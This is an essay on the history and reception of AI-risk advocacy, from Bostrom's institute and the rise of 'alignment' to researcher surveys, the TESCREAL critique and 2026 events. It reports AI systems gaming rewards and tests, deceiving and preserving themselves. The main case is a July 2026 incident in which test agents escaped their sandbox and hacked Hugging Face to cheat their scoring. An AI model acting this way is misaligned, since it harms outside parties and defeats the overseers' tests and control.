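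The most useful result for AI risk was a place in a university. In November 2005 Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, with a name that mentioned neither transhumanism nor the singularity. Its researchers still studied human enhancement, life extension and copying minds onto computers, alongside the risk of extinction, but academics could now find the argument about AI in the work of an Oxford philosopher.

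### Bostrom avoids the word "singularity"

Near the beginning of *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom explained why he avoided the word "singularity". He wrote that people had used it confusedly in many senses and that it had picked up "techno-utopian connotations". Most of these senses and connotations were irrelevant to his argument, so he preferred more exact terms, mainly "intelligence explosion" and "superintelligence".

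Bostrom complained that the word "singularity" was confusing, as Yudkowsky had in 2007 when he wrote of "Singularity paste". But Bostrom also objected to the word's associations, so he was concerned with reputation as well as clarity. Clarity was a good reason, because a reader who knows that the subject is an intelligence explosion can't answer with a criticism of Kurzweil's curves, as the AI researcher in Muehlhauser's anecdote had done.

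The claim was just as sweeping in the new vocabulary, and readers could still find it absurd. Bostrom argued in the book that a superintelligence could easily bring about an existential catastrophe, and described the enormous future humanity would lose.

### From "Friendly AI" to "alignment"

"Alignment" replaced the Singularity Institute's older term, "Friendly AI", in the mid-2010s. In 2014 Nate Soares, Benya Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and Stuart Armstrong wrote *Corrigibility*, a paper about how to build a machine that would let people correct it or switch it off. They presented it at an AAAI workshop in January 2015. Soares and Yudkowsky later said it introduced the term "AI alignment problem" for what they had called the friendly AI problem and others had called the control problem. Russell used similar language in November 2014, when he wrote on the website Edge that his field should try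 to build intelligence provably aligned with human values.

"Friendly" sounds like it describes a machine's character, and it makes people think of a machine with feelings. "Aligned" describes a relation between what a machine pursues and what people want, so a researcher can ask whether even a very simple program is aligned. The term also doesn't imply that the machine is superintelligent, or that anyone should build a superintelligence. These differences probably helped "aligned" spread among researchers, whatever the reason for adopting it.

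Some of the older outlook survived in a research agenda of the same period. Soares and Fallenstein called a system "aligned" if it reliably served human interests, but added in a footnote that a more careful wording would refer to all sentient beings, since they did not want to benefit humans at the expense of animals or conscious machines. The World Transhumanist Association's Declaration had likewise called for the well-being of "all sentience", including artificial minds. Many non-transhumanists who care about animals would agree with the footnote, but few computer scientists would have thought to include machines.

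The broader term "AI safety", which covers any harm an AI system might cause, spread alongside "alignment". Computer scientists already used "safety" for the study of failures in aircraft and medical devices.

### The open letter of 2015

The Future of Life Institute published an open letter, *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence*, in January 2015, after the conference in Puerto Rico that MIRI had helped to organise. The signatories asked for research on how to gain the benefits of AI "while avoiding potential pitfalls", and did not mention superintelligence, extinction or the singularity.

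The Singularity Institute had also written about the benefits of AI when it asked for money in 2002. *Effective Altruism*, a University of Antwerp working paper (Gleiberman, 2023), quotes two of the institute's web pages from that year, which are useful to compare with the letter.

| | Singularity Institute, 2002 | Open letter, 2015 |
|---|---|---|
| What is coming | "The Singularity" | "increasingly capable AI systems" |
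| What it could do | Serve as a means of "directly solving" cancer, AIDS, world hunger and poverty | "the eradication of disease and poverty are not unfathomable" |
| The aim | The "largest possible amount of real good to the greatest number" | "our AI systems must do what we want them to do" |
| What readers should do | Give money: "Is there anywhere else where a small donation would do more good?" | Expand research that can begin today |

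The signatories kept the hope that greater intelligence would end disease and poverty, although they now phrased it as a double negative. They dropped the singularity, the confidence that it would work, and the claim that no other cause could do as much good. Their sentence about AI systems doing what people want expresses the central worry of *Creating Friendly AI*, but an engineer could read it as describing ordinary good work.

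The larger claim was in an accompanying paper by Russell, Daniel Dewey and Tegmark. They cited MIRI's research agenda and listed "the possibility of superintelligent machines" and an intelligence explosion among their research priorities. A researcher who followed the link would have found the singularitarians' main argument in a small part of a long list that also covered unemployment, law and computer security.

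This arrangement allowed people with very different opinions to sign. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun all signed, despite their doubts about the danger, and so did Horvitz and Selman of the AAAI panel.

### Accidents in machine learning

In June 2016 Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and four colleagues from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley went further in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. They defined their subject as accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that results from the poor design of real AI systems. Their main example was a cleaning robot, which they used to illustrate five problems:

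- **Side effects.** The robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking.** Its designers reward it for seeing no mess, so it covers the mess up or switches off its camera.
- **Scalable oversight.** Its owner can't check every decision, but it still has to learn which objects are rubbish and which are somebody's phone.
- **Safe exploration.** It should try out new ways of mopping, but never put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
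- **Distributional shift.** Habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

Amodei and his colleagues left out what they called "extreme scenarios", such as a superintelligent machine with the wrong goal, because they thought these were unnecessary for a useful discussion of accidents and tended to make it speculative and imprecise. They mentioned MIRI and the Future of Humanity Institute under the heading "Futurist Community" and contrasted those groups' work with their own experimental approach. But they argued that studying practical problems would help with long-term risks as well as immediate ones.

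Like the superintelligence that Yudkowsky and Bostrom feared, the robot that hides a mess does exactly what its designers rewarded, not what they meant. The paper kept that mechanism but dropped the assumption that the machine is powerful enough for the mistake to be fatal. A student could then study the problem by experimenting on a small program, which the older literature had rarely made possible. Tallinn had asked for something like this when he told organisations working on existential risk to write code.

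### Gleiberman's argument

Gleiberman argues that transhumanists used these changes to make their programme acceptable, presenting it as a humanitarian effort to protect people from dangerous technology that they still wanted to build. Other critics make a broader charge against several movements, which they group under the acronym TESCREAL.

Her argument depends on a tactic she calls "inoculation". People who admit a project's faults in advance protect it from criticism, as a small dose of a disease protects a patient. Advocates who warn about superintelligent AI look responsible instead of reckless, and they lead people to assume that such a machine is coming. The public then debates how to build it safely rather than whether to build it.

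She finds the theory behind this in Bostrom's 2003 paper "Astronomical Waste". He calculated that colonising space one second earlier would allow more than 10<sup>29</sup> additional human lives. But he concluded that a person who wants as many good lives as possible should put reducing existential risk first, because a catastrophe could prevent all of them. He counted any permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential as an existential catastrophe, so never developing advanced technology could be one too. The theory therefore supports both caution about superintelligence and eventually building it.

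Gleiberman supports her case with several kinds of evidence:

- **Strategy.** She calls Hughes's 2002 paper an important strategy document and reads it as advice to win support by concentrating on safety.
- **Vocabulary.** She writes that "intelligence explosion" and "artificial general intelligence" replaced "Singularity" to create distance from its fringe associations, and that "AI-safety" replaced "Friendly AI".
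- **People and goals.** Bostrom and Yudkowsky were prominent before and after the change. She also finds the Extropians' aims of 1988 strikingly similar to the projects that the FTX Future Fund, a short-lived effective altruist grant-maker, wanted to support in 2022.
- **Money.** Open Philanthropy gave $30 million to OpenAI in 2017, and about $8.3 million to research on ageing at Berkeley.

She also quotes advocates who still expressed the old hope after the vocabulary had changed. In 2015 Bostrom said it would be "a huge tragedy" if people never developed machine intelligence. In 2018 Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, wrote that never building AGI would be a tragedy comparable to AGI wiping humanity out.

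### What the documents support

The documents support her claim that advocates cared about appearances and acted on that concern. Bostrom wrote that he wanted transhumanism to be academically respectable, Hughes wanted to reassure "skittish publics", and Bostrom later said he avoided the word "singularity" partly because of its connotations. She is also right that much of the hope survived. When MIRI changed its name, it announced that its mission had not changed.

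Her evidence from vocabulary is weaker. Good wrote of an "intelligence explosion" in 1965, long before most people had heard of a technological singularity, so Bostrom was returning to an older term that described his argument better. Some of the vocabulary also came from people who were not trying to separate AI risk from its origins. Yudkowsky, who had spent years promoting "singularity", listed the intelligence explosion in 2007 as the version of the singularity he believed in.

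Hughes's paper is poor evidence of a plan for AI risk. He hardly discussed controlling AI, and he ridiculed the people working on it. He was mostly trying to win acceptance for genetic engineering and longer lives, and he wanted transhumanists to accept real regulation, which many of his readers opposed. Concern about AI also predated his advice. Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in June 2001, five months before Hughes was due to present his paper, and the transhumanist Declaration had mentioned extinction before that.

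"Disguise" also implies concealment, but little was concealed. Hughes posted his abstract on the Extropians' own mailing list and signed it as a member of the association's executive committee. Soares published his remark on MIRI's website, and Bostrom made his to the *Washington Post*. Gleiberman herself describes one of the tensions in Bostrom's position as "hidden in plain sight". Someone who read only the 2015 letter would not have learned about these beliefs, but could easily have found them by looking up the people behind it.

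There was also probably no single programme to disguise. *Cosmos politanism*, a scholarly study of transhumanist political thought since the First World War, describes socialist and liberal versions, with goals ranging from a Marxist world state to an anarchic free market. Its findings support Gleiberman's view that transhumanist ideas lie behind current debates about existential risk, but they fit less well with the idea of a programme that never changed.

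One reply to Gleiberman is that people changed their minds, as Yudkowsky did about the danger of superintelligence. She writes that effective altruists consider it wrong-headed to halt or ban the development of superintelligence. Within a year of her paper, however, MIRI was calling for an international halt, and by 2025 Soares was arguing for a global ban on advanced AI research.

Soares may still believe that never building AGI would be a tragedy, since the ban he now supports could be temporary. In the paper that Gleiberman treats as the movement's guiding text, Bostrom calculated that lowering existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years. By that reasoning, Soares can keep his old hope and still support a ban. Gleiberman is therefore right that the movement's ultimate goals have persisted, but wrong to conclude that people with those goals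 must want AI quickly.

Another reply is that many newcomers never held the older beliefs. Russell had raised the question in his 1995 textbook without needing transhumanism to do it. *Concrete Problems* had more mixed origins. Paul Christiano, who co-wrote it, had been at the workshop with Yudkowsky in November 2012. But his co-authors Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt were the visitors who had told MIRI in October 2013 that they doubted its approach. This scientific disagreement, three years before they published a different kind of research, is hard to explain if they were only presenting the institute's programme more politely.

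Advocates can also state the technical problem without appealing to transhumanist beliefs. Someone who thinks all of transhumanism is nonsense can still worry about a machine that hides a mess instead of cleaning it up. In 1960 Norbert Wiener warned that people who give a machine a purpose and can't easily interfere with it had better be sure the purpose is the one they really want, and he didn't mention immortality or space colonisation.

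Gleiberman could accept this and still object to the effects. She argues that work funded as safety has helped companies build more powerful systems, and names OpenAI as the main example. She also points to Pieter Abbeel, a Berkeley roboticist who received safety grants and later co-founded a company that makes robots to replace warehouse workers. But what Abbeel did after receiving the grants doesn't show what the safety research itself achieved. The OpenAI example is stronger, and Altman's tribute to Yudkowsky supports it. Still, safety research can speed up AI whether or not its funders are hiding anything.

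### What milder wording may have cost

People who accept the original warning have the opposite complaint, that the new wording hid too much. Krueger thought *Concrete Problems* and the first AI safety workshop at a leading machine-learning conference gave the subject some legitimacy in 2016. But he met polite indifference at conferences, which suggests that researchers had accepted AI safety as a speciality like any other without accepting that their own work might be dangerous.

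The 2015 letter had the same weakness. LeCun could sign it and go on dismissing the danger, because he had agreed only that AI should be robust and beneficial. Almost anyone would agree with that, so the signatures are poor evidence that researchers took the risk of extinction seriously.

The broad terms also came to cover other work. In 2022 OpenAI described training its language models to follow users' instructions as "aligning" them. The training was a way to get a machine to do what people want, but it was also a way to make a better product. Yudkowsky and others felt that "safety" and "alignment" no longer conveyed the danger, and began to write, half-jokingly, of "AI notkilleveryoneism".

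Moderate wording can also make people more suspicious. When someone writes a sober document and a critic discovers that they have also written about colonising the galaxy, the sobriety begins to look like a trick. Yudkowsky had decided in 2000, for a similar reason, not to hide the strange parts.

Despite these drawbacks, the milder wording gave researchers problems they could work on without first accepting a prediction about superintelligence. Nobody knows how many would have accepted the prediction if advocates had kept insisting on it. *Superintelligence* had made the full claim in careful academic language in 2014, and most AI researchers were not persuaded. Hinton and Bengio signed the mild letter a few months later and did not speak of AI as an urgent danger to humanity until 2023. Eight years is too long for the letter alone to have persuaded them, but signing it evidently did not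 stop them from changing their minds.

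## When did acceptance come, and what brought it?

Different groups accepted AI risk at different times. A few donors and eminent scientists took it up in 2014 and 2015, and machine-learning researchers began to treat it as a legitimate speciality in 2016. In 2023, several leading researchers in the field called AI a danger to humanity. Governments then opened small institutes, but most politicians paid little attention until September 2026.

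### The record

| Date | What happened | Who accepted what |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Hawking, Russell and Tegmark publish a warning; Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence*; Musk says that with AI "we are summoning the demon" | Famous people, including one leading AI researcher, treat loss of control as a real danger |
| January 2015 | AI researchers sign the Future of Life Institute's open letter; Musk gives the institute $10 million for research | Researchers agree that AI needs safety research, and a donor pays for some |
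| 2016 | Amodei, Olah and colleagues publish *Concrete Problems*; a leading machine-learning conference hosts its first AI safety workshop; Russell opens a research centre at Berkeley | Machine-learning researchers and a major university accept safety as a speciality |
| May 2023 | Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic sign a statement on extinction | Leaders of the field say publicly that AI could end humanity |
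| November 2023 | Britain hosts a summit on AI safety; Britain and the United States announce safety institutes | Governments give the subject to officials, without binding laws |
| July 2026 | Employees of AI companies publish a letter, "Pacing the Frontier" | Staff ask for a slower pace |
| September 2026 | Amodei calls for slower development and Altman agrees; six companies sign an accord at the White House | Company heads and a president accept that the most advanced AI needs outside checks |

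The 2023 statement went much further than the 2015 letter, which had not mentioned extinction. It was a one-sentence call for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as seriously as pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of scientists and technology leaders signed it, according to the magazine New Humanist.

Donors took up AI risk at about the same time as the first researchers. Over the following decade, wealthy technology donors spent hundreds of millions of dollars on university grants, nonprofits and fellowships, according to La Nación's *Durante años advirtieron que la IA podría matar a todos los humanos* (2026), a Spanish version of a *Washington Post* report. Some of the largest donors, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, were already convinced, so their donations are weak evidence of what an ordinary grant committee thought. But the universities that took the money had at least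 decided that the subject would not harm their reputations.

Governments have committed least. The British and American institutes test advanced models and publish their findings, but New Humanist points out that no legislature created them and that companies are free to ignore their recommendations. The July 2026 letter apparently had some effect on employers. In *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE, Leopold's Fund CRASH*, the podcaster Shapira (2026) linked to a July news report that OpenAI and Anthropic had formally backed a plan to slow AI that writes its own code. The White House accord of 29 September is voluntary, according to the Associated Press.

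### What researchers told the surveys

AI Impacts, a Berkeley research group that began as a MIRI project, has run four surveys of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences. Katja Grace, who led all four, recalls in the group's *FAQ* that the paper on the first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

| Survey | Responses | Response rate | Even odds of machines beating people at every task | Median risk of extinction or similar | Want more safety research |
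|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 5% | About half |
| 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2059 | 5% | About 70% |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 5% | About 70% |
| December 2024 | 2,052, of which 1,580 analysed | 10% | 2042 | 10% | 72% |

The forecast dates and the 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article on the latest results from AI Impacts, published in September 2026. The 2023 sample and response rate come from AI Impacts, and the other figures come from the published results of the earlier surveys.

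The risk column combines answers to two questions. In 2016 Grace's team asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of such machines would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. In later rounds they also asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. In 2023 the median answer to both questions was 5 per cent, so the change of question probably makes little difference.

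Between 2016 and 2022, the share of researchers who wanted more safety research rose by about twenty percentage points, though their forecasts of when such machines would arrive and how dangerous they would be hardly changed. If support had depended only on how near powerful AI seemed, it should have stayed about the same. By then the open letter, *Concrete Problems* and the first workshops had appeared, and a researcher could support safety work without seeming odd. The rise is the best sign in the surveys that the milder wording worked, although "safety" had also come to cover ordinary faults that anybody would want to fix.

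The next year's results don't fit either explanation as well. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and by October 2023 researchers expected machines to beat people at every task twelve years sooner than they had in 2022. Their median estimate of the risk stayed the same until the 2024 survey, when it doubled. By then Hinton and Bengio had been warning the public for more than a year.

The doubling of the median overstates the change, because people tend to answer such questions in round numbers and a modest shift can push the median from 5 to 10. The average answer rose much less, from 16.2 per cent in 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026) to 18.3 per cent in 2024. Still, half of the researchers in the latest survey put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and about a quarter put it at 25 per cent or more.

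Nine in ten of the people AI Impacts invited to the 2024 survey did not reply, and worried researchers may have been more likely to reply. In an extreme case of self-selection, people attending a public event on the subject at Harvard gave an average estimate of about 50 per cent before it began, though they were answering a slightly different question. Grace's team did not advertise its survey as being about danger, so self-selection probably affected its results much less. The team also thinks it reached too few researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at conferences.

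Many respondents gave AI risk a substantial probability without making it their main worry. In the 2024 survey, 83 per cent said false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, while 46 per cent said the same of powerful AI with badly chosen goals. In a separate study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, which Portfolio also describes, only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern in a free-text answer. AI Impacts' respondents also disagreed about how fast AI should progress. In 2024, 34 per cent preferred a faster pace than the current one and 34 per cent preferred a slower one.

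None of these surveys covers the summer of 2026. The website Cybernews polled 103 researchers in early October, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026). About 30 per cent thought it very plausible that self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another third thought it somewhat plausible. Only 8 per cent dismissed the idea entirely, though the sample is too small to compare with Grace's.

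### Taboo or disbelief

Researchers would have kept quiet about AI risk whether the subject was taboo or they simply didn't believe in the danger. In an anonymous survey, researchers who feared for their reputations should have admitted more worry than they did among colleagues, while those who thought the danger absurd should still have given it almost no chance.

The earliest useful poll was taken in 2012 and 2013, before Russell's campaign or Bostrom's book had much influence. *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) surveyed four groups of experts when the issue was, in some quarters, "ignored or considered science fiction". Overall, the experts put the chance that superintelligence would turn out bad or extremely bad for humanity at about one in three. Even the 29 respondents from a list of the hundred most-cited AI researchers gave existential catastrophe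 an average chance of 8 per cent.

A taboo on discussing the risk explains these answers better than disbelief in it does. A scientist who thinks a project has an 8 per cent chance of destroying humanity has an excellent reason to mention it, but hardly any did. However, the respondents may not represent the field, because two of the four groups had attended specialist conferences that attracted people interested in the subject, and few of the hundred most-cited researchers replied.

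Inattention may explain more than either. A researcher who has never thought about extinction can answer "5 per cent" on a survey because zero seems too confident. The polite strangers Krueger met at conferences behaved like people who had not thought about it, and only 3 per cent of researchers named existential risk unprompted, which fits the same explanation. On this reading, most researchers had a loose opinion rather than a hidden fear, and nobody had given them a reason to act on it. It would have taken a respectable colleague or a frightening AI system to make them examine it.

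There is better evidence of concealment inside the AI companies. Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. He wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose sensible-sounding words for the press, but "I hear the same people express fear privately", quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). Samuel Marks, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, added that more senior employees are generally more worried.

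Others spoke out within days. Geoffrey Irving, the former chief scientist of Britain's AI Security Institute, put the chance of everyone dying because of superintelligence at about 50 per cent, according to Nautilus' *AI Engineers Are Having Their Oppenheimer “Destroyer of Worlds” Moment*. The nonprofit Palisade Research then released interviews with twelve current and former employees of the leading companies. The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk* reported that one of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, gave a figure of at least 10 per cent and called it "ridiculously high".

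The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, described this as a preference cascade, in which people reveal an opinion they had hidden once they see others doing so. He said current employees appear less often in such interviews because company culture, and sometimes company rules, discourage them from talking. Palisade found its interviewees mostly through its own contacts and, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, admits they are not a representative sample.

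Even if thezvi is right about the companies, this taboo differs from the one that critics of the singularitarian origins describe. An Anthropic employee in 2026 had no reason to fear that colleagues would think him a crank for worrying about superintelligence, since many of them worried too, but he did have to think about his employer, the press and a planned sale of shares. Critics therefore can't use the confessions of 2026 to show that researchers in 2005 were also hiding their fears.

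### What changed Hinton's and Bengio's minds

Hinton and Bengio are a better test because they had publicly played down the danger before changing their minds. Hinton left Google in 2023 to "talk about the dangers of AI" more freely, according to the magazine *Prospect*. That May, he told the *New York Times* that he had believed machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but no longer thought so.

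His technical reason was that computers can share what they learn faster than brains can. People can pass on what they learn only slowly, through speech or writing. Identical copies of a neural network can study different material and then combine the numerical changes each has made, so every copy gains what all the others have learned. Hinton had long assumed that making artificial networks more like the brain would make them better. By 2023 he suspected that they already had a better way to learn than the brain did.

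Bengio said his own view changed in the months after ChatGPT appeared, when he realised that human-level AI might be much closer than he had thought. He already knew the argument for AI risk, and Krueger remembered that by about 2016 Bengio considered it a valid concern that a few people should study, but less pressing than other problems. More recently, Bengio has told New Humanist about early signs that models can deceive people and act to preserve themselves.

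Both men had heard of the danger before 2023. They had signed the 2015 letter, and Hinton could have read Bostrom's argument at any time after 2014. They came to see the problem as urgent because of the new AI systems. Selman had given much the same explanation for his AAAI colleagues' growing concern.

The founders' arguments still shaped what people like Hinton worried about. A computer that learns quickly and talks well is not obviously a threat. To explain why it might be dangerous, Hinton pointed out that more control helps with almost any task. People close to the Singularity Institute had worked out this idea, called instrumental convergence, and Bostrom had made it widely known.

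Seeing AI's new abilities did not persuade everyone, either. LeCun watched the same systems improve and still rated the risk from AI below that of an asteroid strike.

In 2026 others described changes of mind much like Hinton's. Seth Lazar, a philosopher at Johns Hopkins University, told the *Washington Post* that he had wanted the field to concentrate on more immediate harms because it might never build anything powerful enough to threaten civilisation. He became less sure of this when models learned to reason through problems, and again in late 2025 when AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer, began to work well. He now thinks serious risks are close, though he still considers extinction too large a leap. Nathan Lambert, a former researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, had not taken seriously Amodei's prediction that AI would take over programming, but AI now writes Lambert's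 code. He credits safety advocates with remarkable foresight about technology, but warns that this does not make their more speculative predictions true.

Paul Christiano had accepted the argument long before. He attended the Singularity Institute's workshop on logic in November 2012 and later became head of safety at the American government's main AI agency. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes him as now seeing a "meaningful risk" that people will irreversibly lose control very soon. In their introduction to his recent lectures, *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano and Wiblin (2026) explain that he was alarmed because current training produces models that pursue high scores and will cheat and lie to get them, and because the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly when developers punish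 the cheating. He could now support the original worry with recent observations.

### Evan Hubinger's two warnings

The *Washington Post* compared two warnings by Evan Hubinger, in a report that *La Nación* published in Spanish and Reporter.gr summarised in Greek. In the summer of 2022, three years out of university, he gave a talk in Berkeley and attracted little notice. He was then a researcher at MIRI, which the report describes only as a little-known nonprofit. In September 2026, he gave a similar warning as the leader of a team at Anthropic, and people viewed it tens of millions of times.

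The obvious conclusion is that the messenger made the difference, as the stigma claim predicts. But much else had changed in four years.

| | 2022 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hubinger's employer | MIRI | Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares at a valuation of more than $1 trillion |
| Audience | People on a fellowship to learn about AI safety, and readers of an online forum | Anyone on X who was following Coxon's resignation |
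| What he said | His guess was that an AI would kill people once it believed it could | AI could kill all humans, with a chance above 10 per cent in the next decade, and Anthropic had no plan to solve alignment for superintelligence |
| What AI could do | ChatGPT was still some months away | Agents were writing software and solving hard mathematical problems |
| Recent incidents | Nothing comparable | Agents from OpenAI had hacked another company, and Anthropic had admitted that its models broke into three |

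The largest incident took place in July 2026. OpenAI was testing how well its agents could hack when they escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to an investigation that SMARTmania summarises, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and roughly 700 joined the attack, mainly to find out how the test would score them so that they could cheat. Singularitarians had for years described machines that pursue a goal in ways nobody intended, and this was a real example. Readers of the Effective Altruism Forum had known the theory for a decade, but one writer there responded with a post titled *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, and described feeling it "for the first time".

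Coxon's resignation also gave Hubinger someone with a large audience to reply to, which he had lacked in 2022. Hubinger replied within minutes, and Coxon's post reached over 110 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Fortune (2026) soon put the number above 150 million.

More senior people at the same companies had said similar things earlier and caused less commotion. Altman called superintelligence the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence in 2015. In 2025 Amodei, who runs Anthropic, put the chance that things would go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, according to Hindustan Times' *How Would AI Actually Kill Us All?*. An important job at an AI company therefore doesn't explain why Hubinger, one of Amodei's employees, got more attention a year later. The most likely explanation is what had happened in between,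 although Hubinger's phrasing was also much blunter.

Coxon was even less eminent. Prospect found it odd that a junior researcher had set off a political scramble with claims that Bostrom and Hawking had made years before. Unlike Yudkowsky, he had the authority of an insider who gives up a good job. But other people had left OpenAI over safety in earlier years without the same effect. Credible messengers were available well before 2026, but most people noticed them only after machines had begun to misbehave in public.

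Some critics give less flattering explanations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported in April that David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for the public's dislike of AI. Safety organisations had indeed begun paying social-media personalities to talk about the danger. Those payments may have prepared an audience, but they can't explain a sudden jump five months later. A *New York Times* essay, which Antena 3's *Gândirea apocaliptică* reproduces in Romanian, compares the alarm with earlier panics over climate and Covid. A general sense of catastrophe could make people quicker to believe a warning, but that sense had already lasted for years.

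Others suspected Anthropic of using fear as marketing before its share sale. Thezvi replies that companies discourage their staff from talking about extinction, which they wouldn't do if they wanted the publicity. The warning also threatened to complicate the sale, according to The Information's *Why An Anthropic Researcher’s Terminator-Style Warning Caught Fire*.

Polls suggest that the public had believed in the danger for some time. YouGov found that the share of Britons who ranked AI among the three likeliest causes of human extinction rose from 7 per cent in 2022 to 17 per cent in 2023. In October 2025 it asked 1,770 American adults how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53 per cent said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), a blog post. A poll for Politico a week after Coxon resigned found that 17 per cent of Americans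 thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20 per cent saw a significant risk and 26 per cent a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The pollsters asked different questions, so the figures don't measure a trend, but most Americans evidently thought AI might be deadly without having to hear it from Coxon or Hubinger.

Attention to AI rose sharply in September. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that AI had gained as much importance to voters in one week as in the previous year, though it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Marketplace's *Only in San Francisco* (2026) reports that people in the Bay Area's AI circles had discussed losing control of AI for years before politicians noticed.

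Politicians then moved quickly. Nate Soares of MIRI, who used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention, arranged to meet one member of Congress, and about six came with urgent questions. One congressman, Greg Casar, already took the danger seriously after reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book that Soares and Yudkowsky published in 2025. The founders' argument had convinced at least one legislator directly, and July's hack and Coxon's resignation helped get the others interested. Senator Bernie Sanders promised a bill to ban superintelligence and pause AI development. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, worried more about losing ground to China, and President Trump said that AI would do "more good than bad", according to The Week's *Will AI end humanity?*.

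### The old words come back

By 2025 companies were again using words that advocates of AI risk had spent years avoiding or softening. Meta named a new division Meta Superintelligence Labs that summer, and Altman published an essay called "The Gentle Singularity". In 2026 he and Hassabis both said that the singularity had begun or was close.

Governments then adopted the word "superintelligence" too. In September 2026, Trump and the six companies signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". A few days earlier, the United States had announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, although Reuters reported that China called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" in its statement.

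Such words had a bad reputation largely because the technology seemed distant. Businesses now say they are trying to build superintelligence, and most people have used an AI that can hold a conversation, so the words no longer make listeners think first of Kurzweil's curves or eternal life. The head of a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars has put one in a title, which would be unlikely if the words were discreditable in themselves.

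The old vocabulary may still have done harm in 2005, when AI could do little and researchers had few other ways to judge an unknown institute. The milder terms of 2014 to 2016 may have kept university researchers working on the subject until AI improved, after which the choice of terms mattered less.

Governments have also been selective, adopting "superintelligence", the term Bostrom preferred, and leaving "singularity" to enthusiasts such as Altman. Sanders can propose a ban on superintelligence without invoking the singularitarian promise of an end to death. Few voters would guess that the people who first organised against the danger had wanted to build a superintelligence by 2010.

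## Do the origins still count against AI risk?

Most voters don't know who first organised against AI risk, but some scholars and journalists do, and they treat the history as a reason to distrust the warning. Gleiberman's charge of disguise is one version of this criticism. A better-known version comes from Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies the harm AI does to marginalised people, and Émile Torres, a philosopher who once belonged to the movement.

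### The TESCREAL thesis

TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Modern cosmists hope that people will merge with machines and spread through space. Longtermists think that improving the far future is a key moral priority. Gebru and Torres treated all seven as one bundle in a 2024 paper. Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarised its argument, which runs roughly as follows:

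1. Eugenics came in two waves. Francis Galton and his followers wanted to improve humanity by controlling who had children. In the 1990s, genetic engineering revived the ambition by making it seem possible to improve people within a single generation.
2. Twentieth-century eugenicists developed transhumanism, and the other six ideologies are closely connected to it. Many of the same people belong to several of the seven groups.
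3. All seven promise a paradise and fear an apocalypse. Believers think that AGI could solve every problem or kill everyone, and that the prize justifies the danger.
4. Old prejudices survive in these groups, for example in their preoccupation with IQ.
5. Rich sympathisers, among them Thiel, Musk, Tallinn and Moskovitz, have put tens of billions of dollars into the bundle and so encouraged the race to build AGI.
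6. Nobody can design proper tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything, so the race produces unsafe systems. Companies that call this work "safety" avoid answering for the harm they already do.

The second step has some basis. Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But the worry about losing control of machines has other sources, including Wiener and Turing.

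The sixth step is the strongest, and its strength does not depend on Galton. Navaie (2026) makes nearly the same point in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* while taking the danger of catastrophe seriously. A general-purpose system has an unlimited range of possible inputs and outputs, so no finite set of tests can prove it safe.

Gebru and Torres also mainly explained why people try to build AGI, and concluded that researchers should build systems with a defined purpose instead. A reader could accept all six steps and still fear that the companies will succeed in building AGI and lose control of it. On whether to build AGI, Gebru and Torres are closer to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a ban, than to any company that hopes to build it safely.

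In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, Ozy Brennan describes TESCREALism as a loosely connected group of beliefs popular in Silicon Valley and doubts that the label is useful at all. The people it covers disagree about AI risk. Jaiswal's list of rich sympathisers includes both the investor Marc Andreessen, who has compared those who warn about AI to an apocalypse cult, and Tallinn, who has funded such warnings for years.

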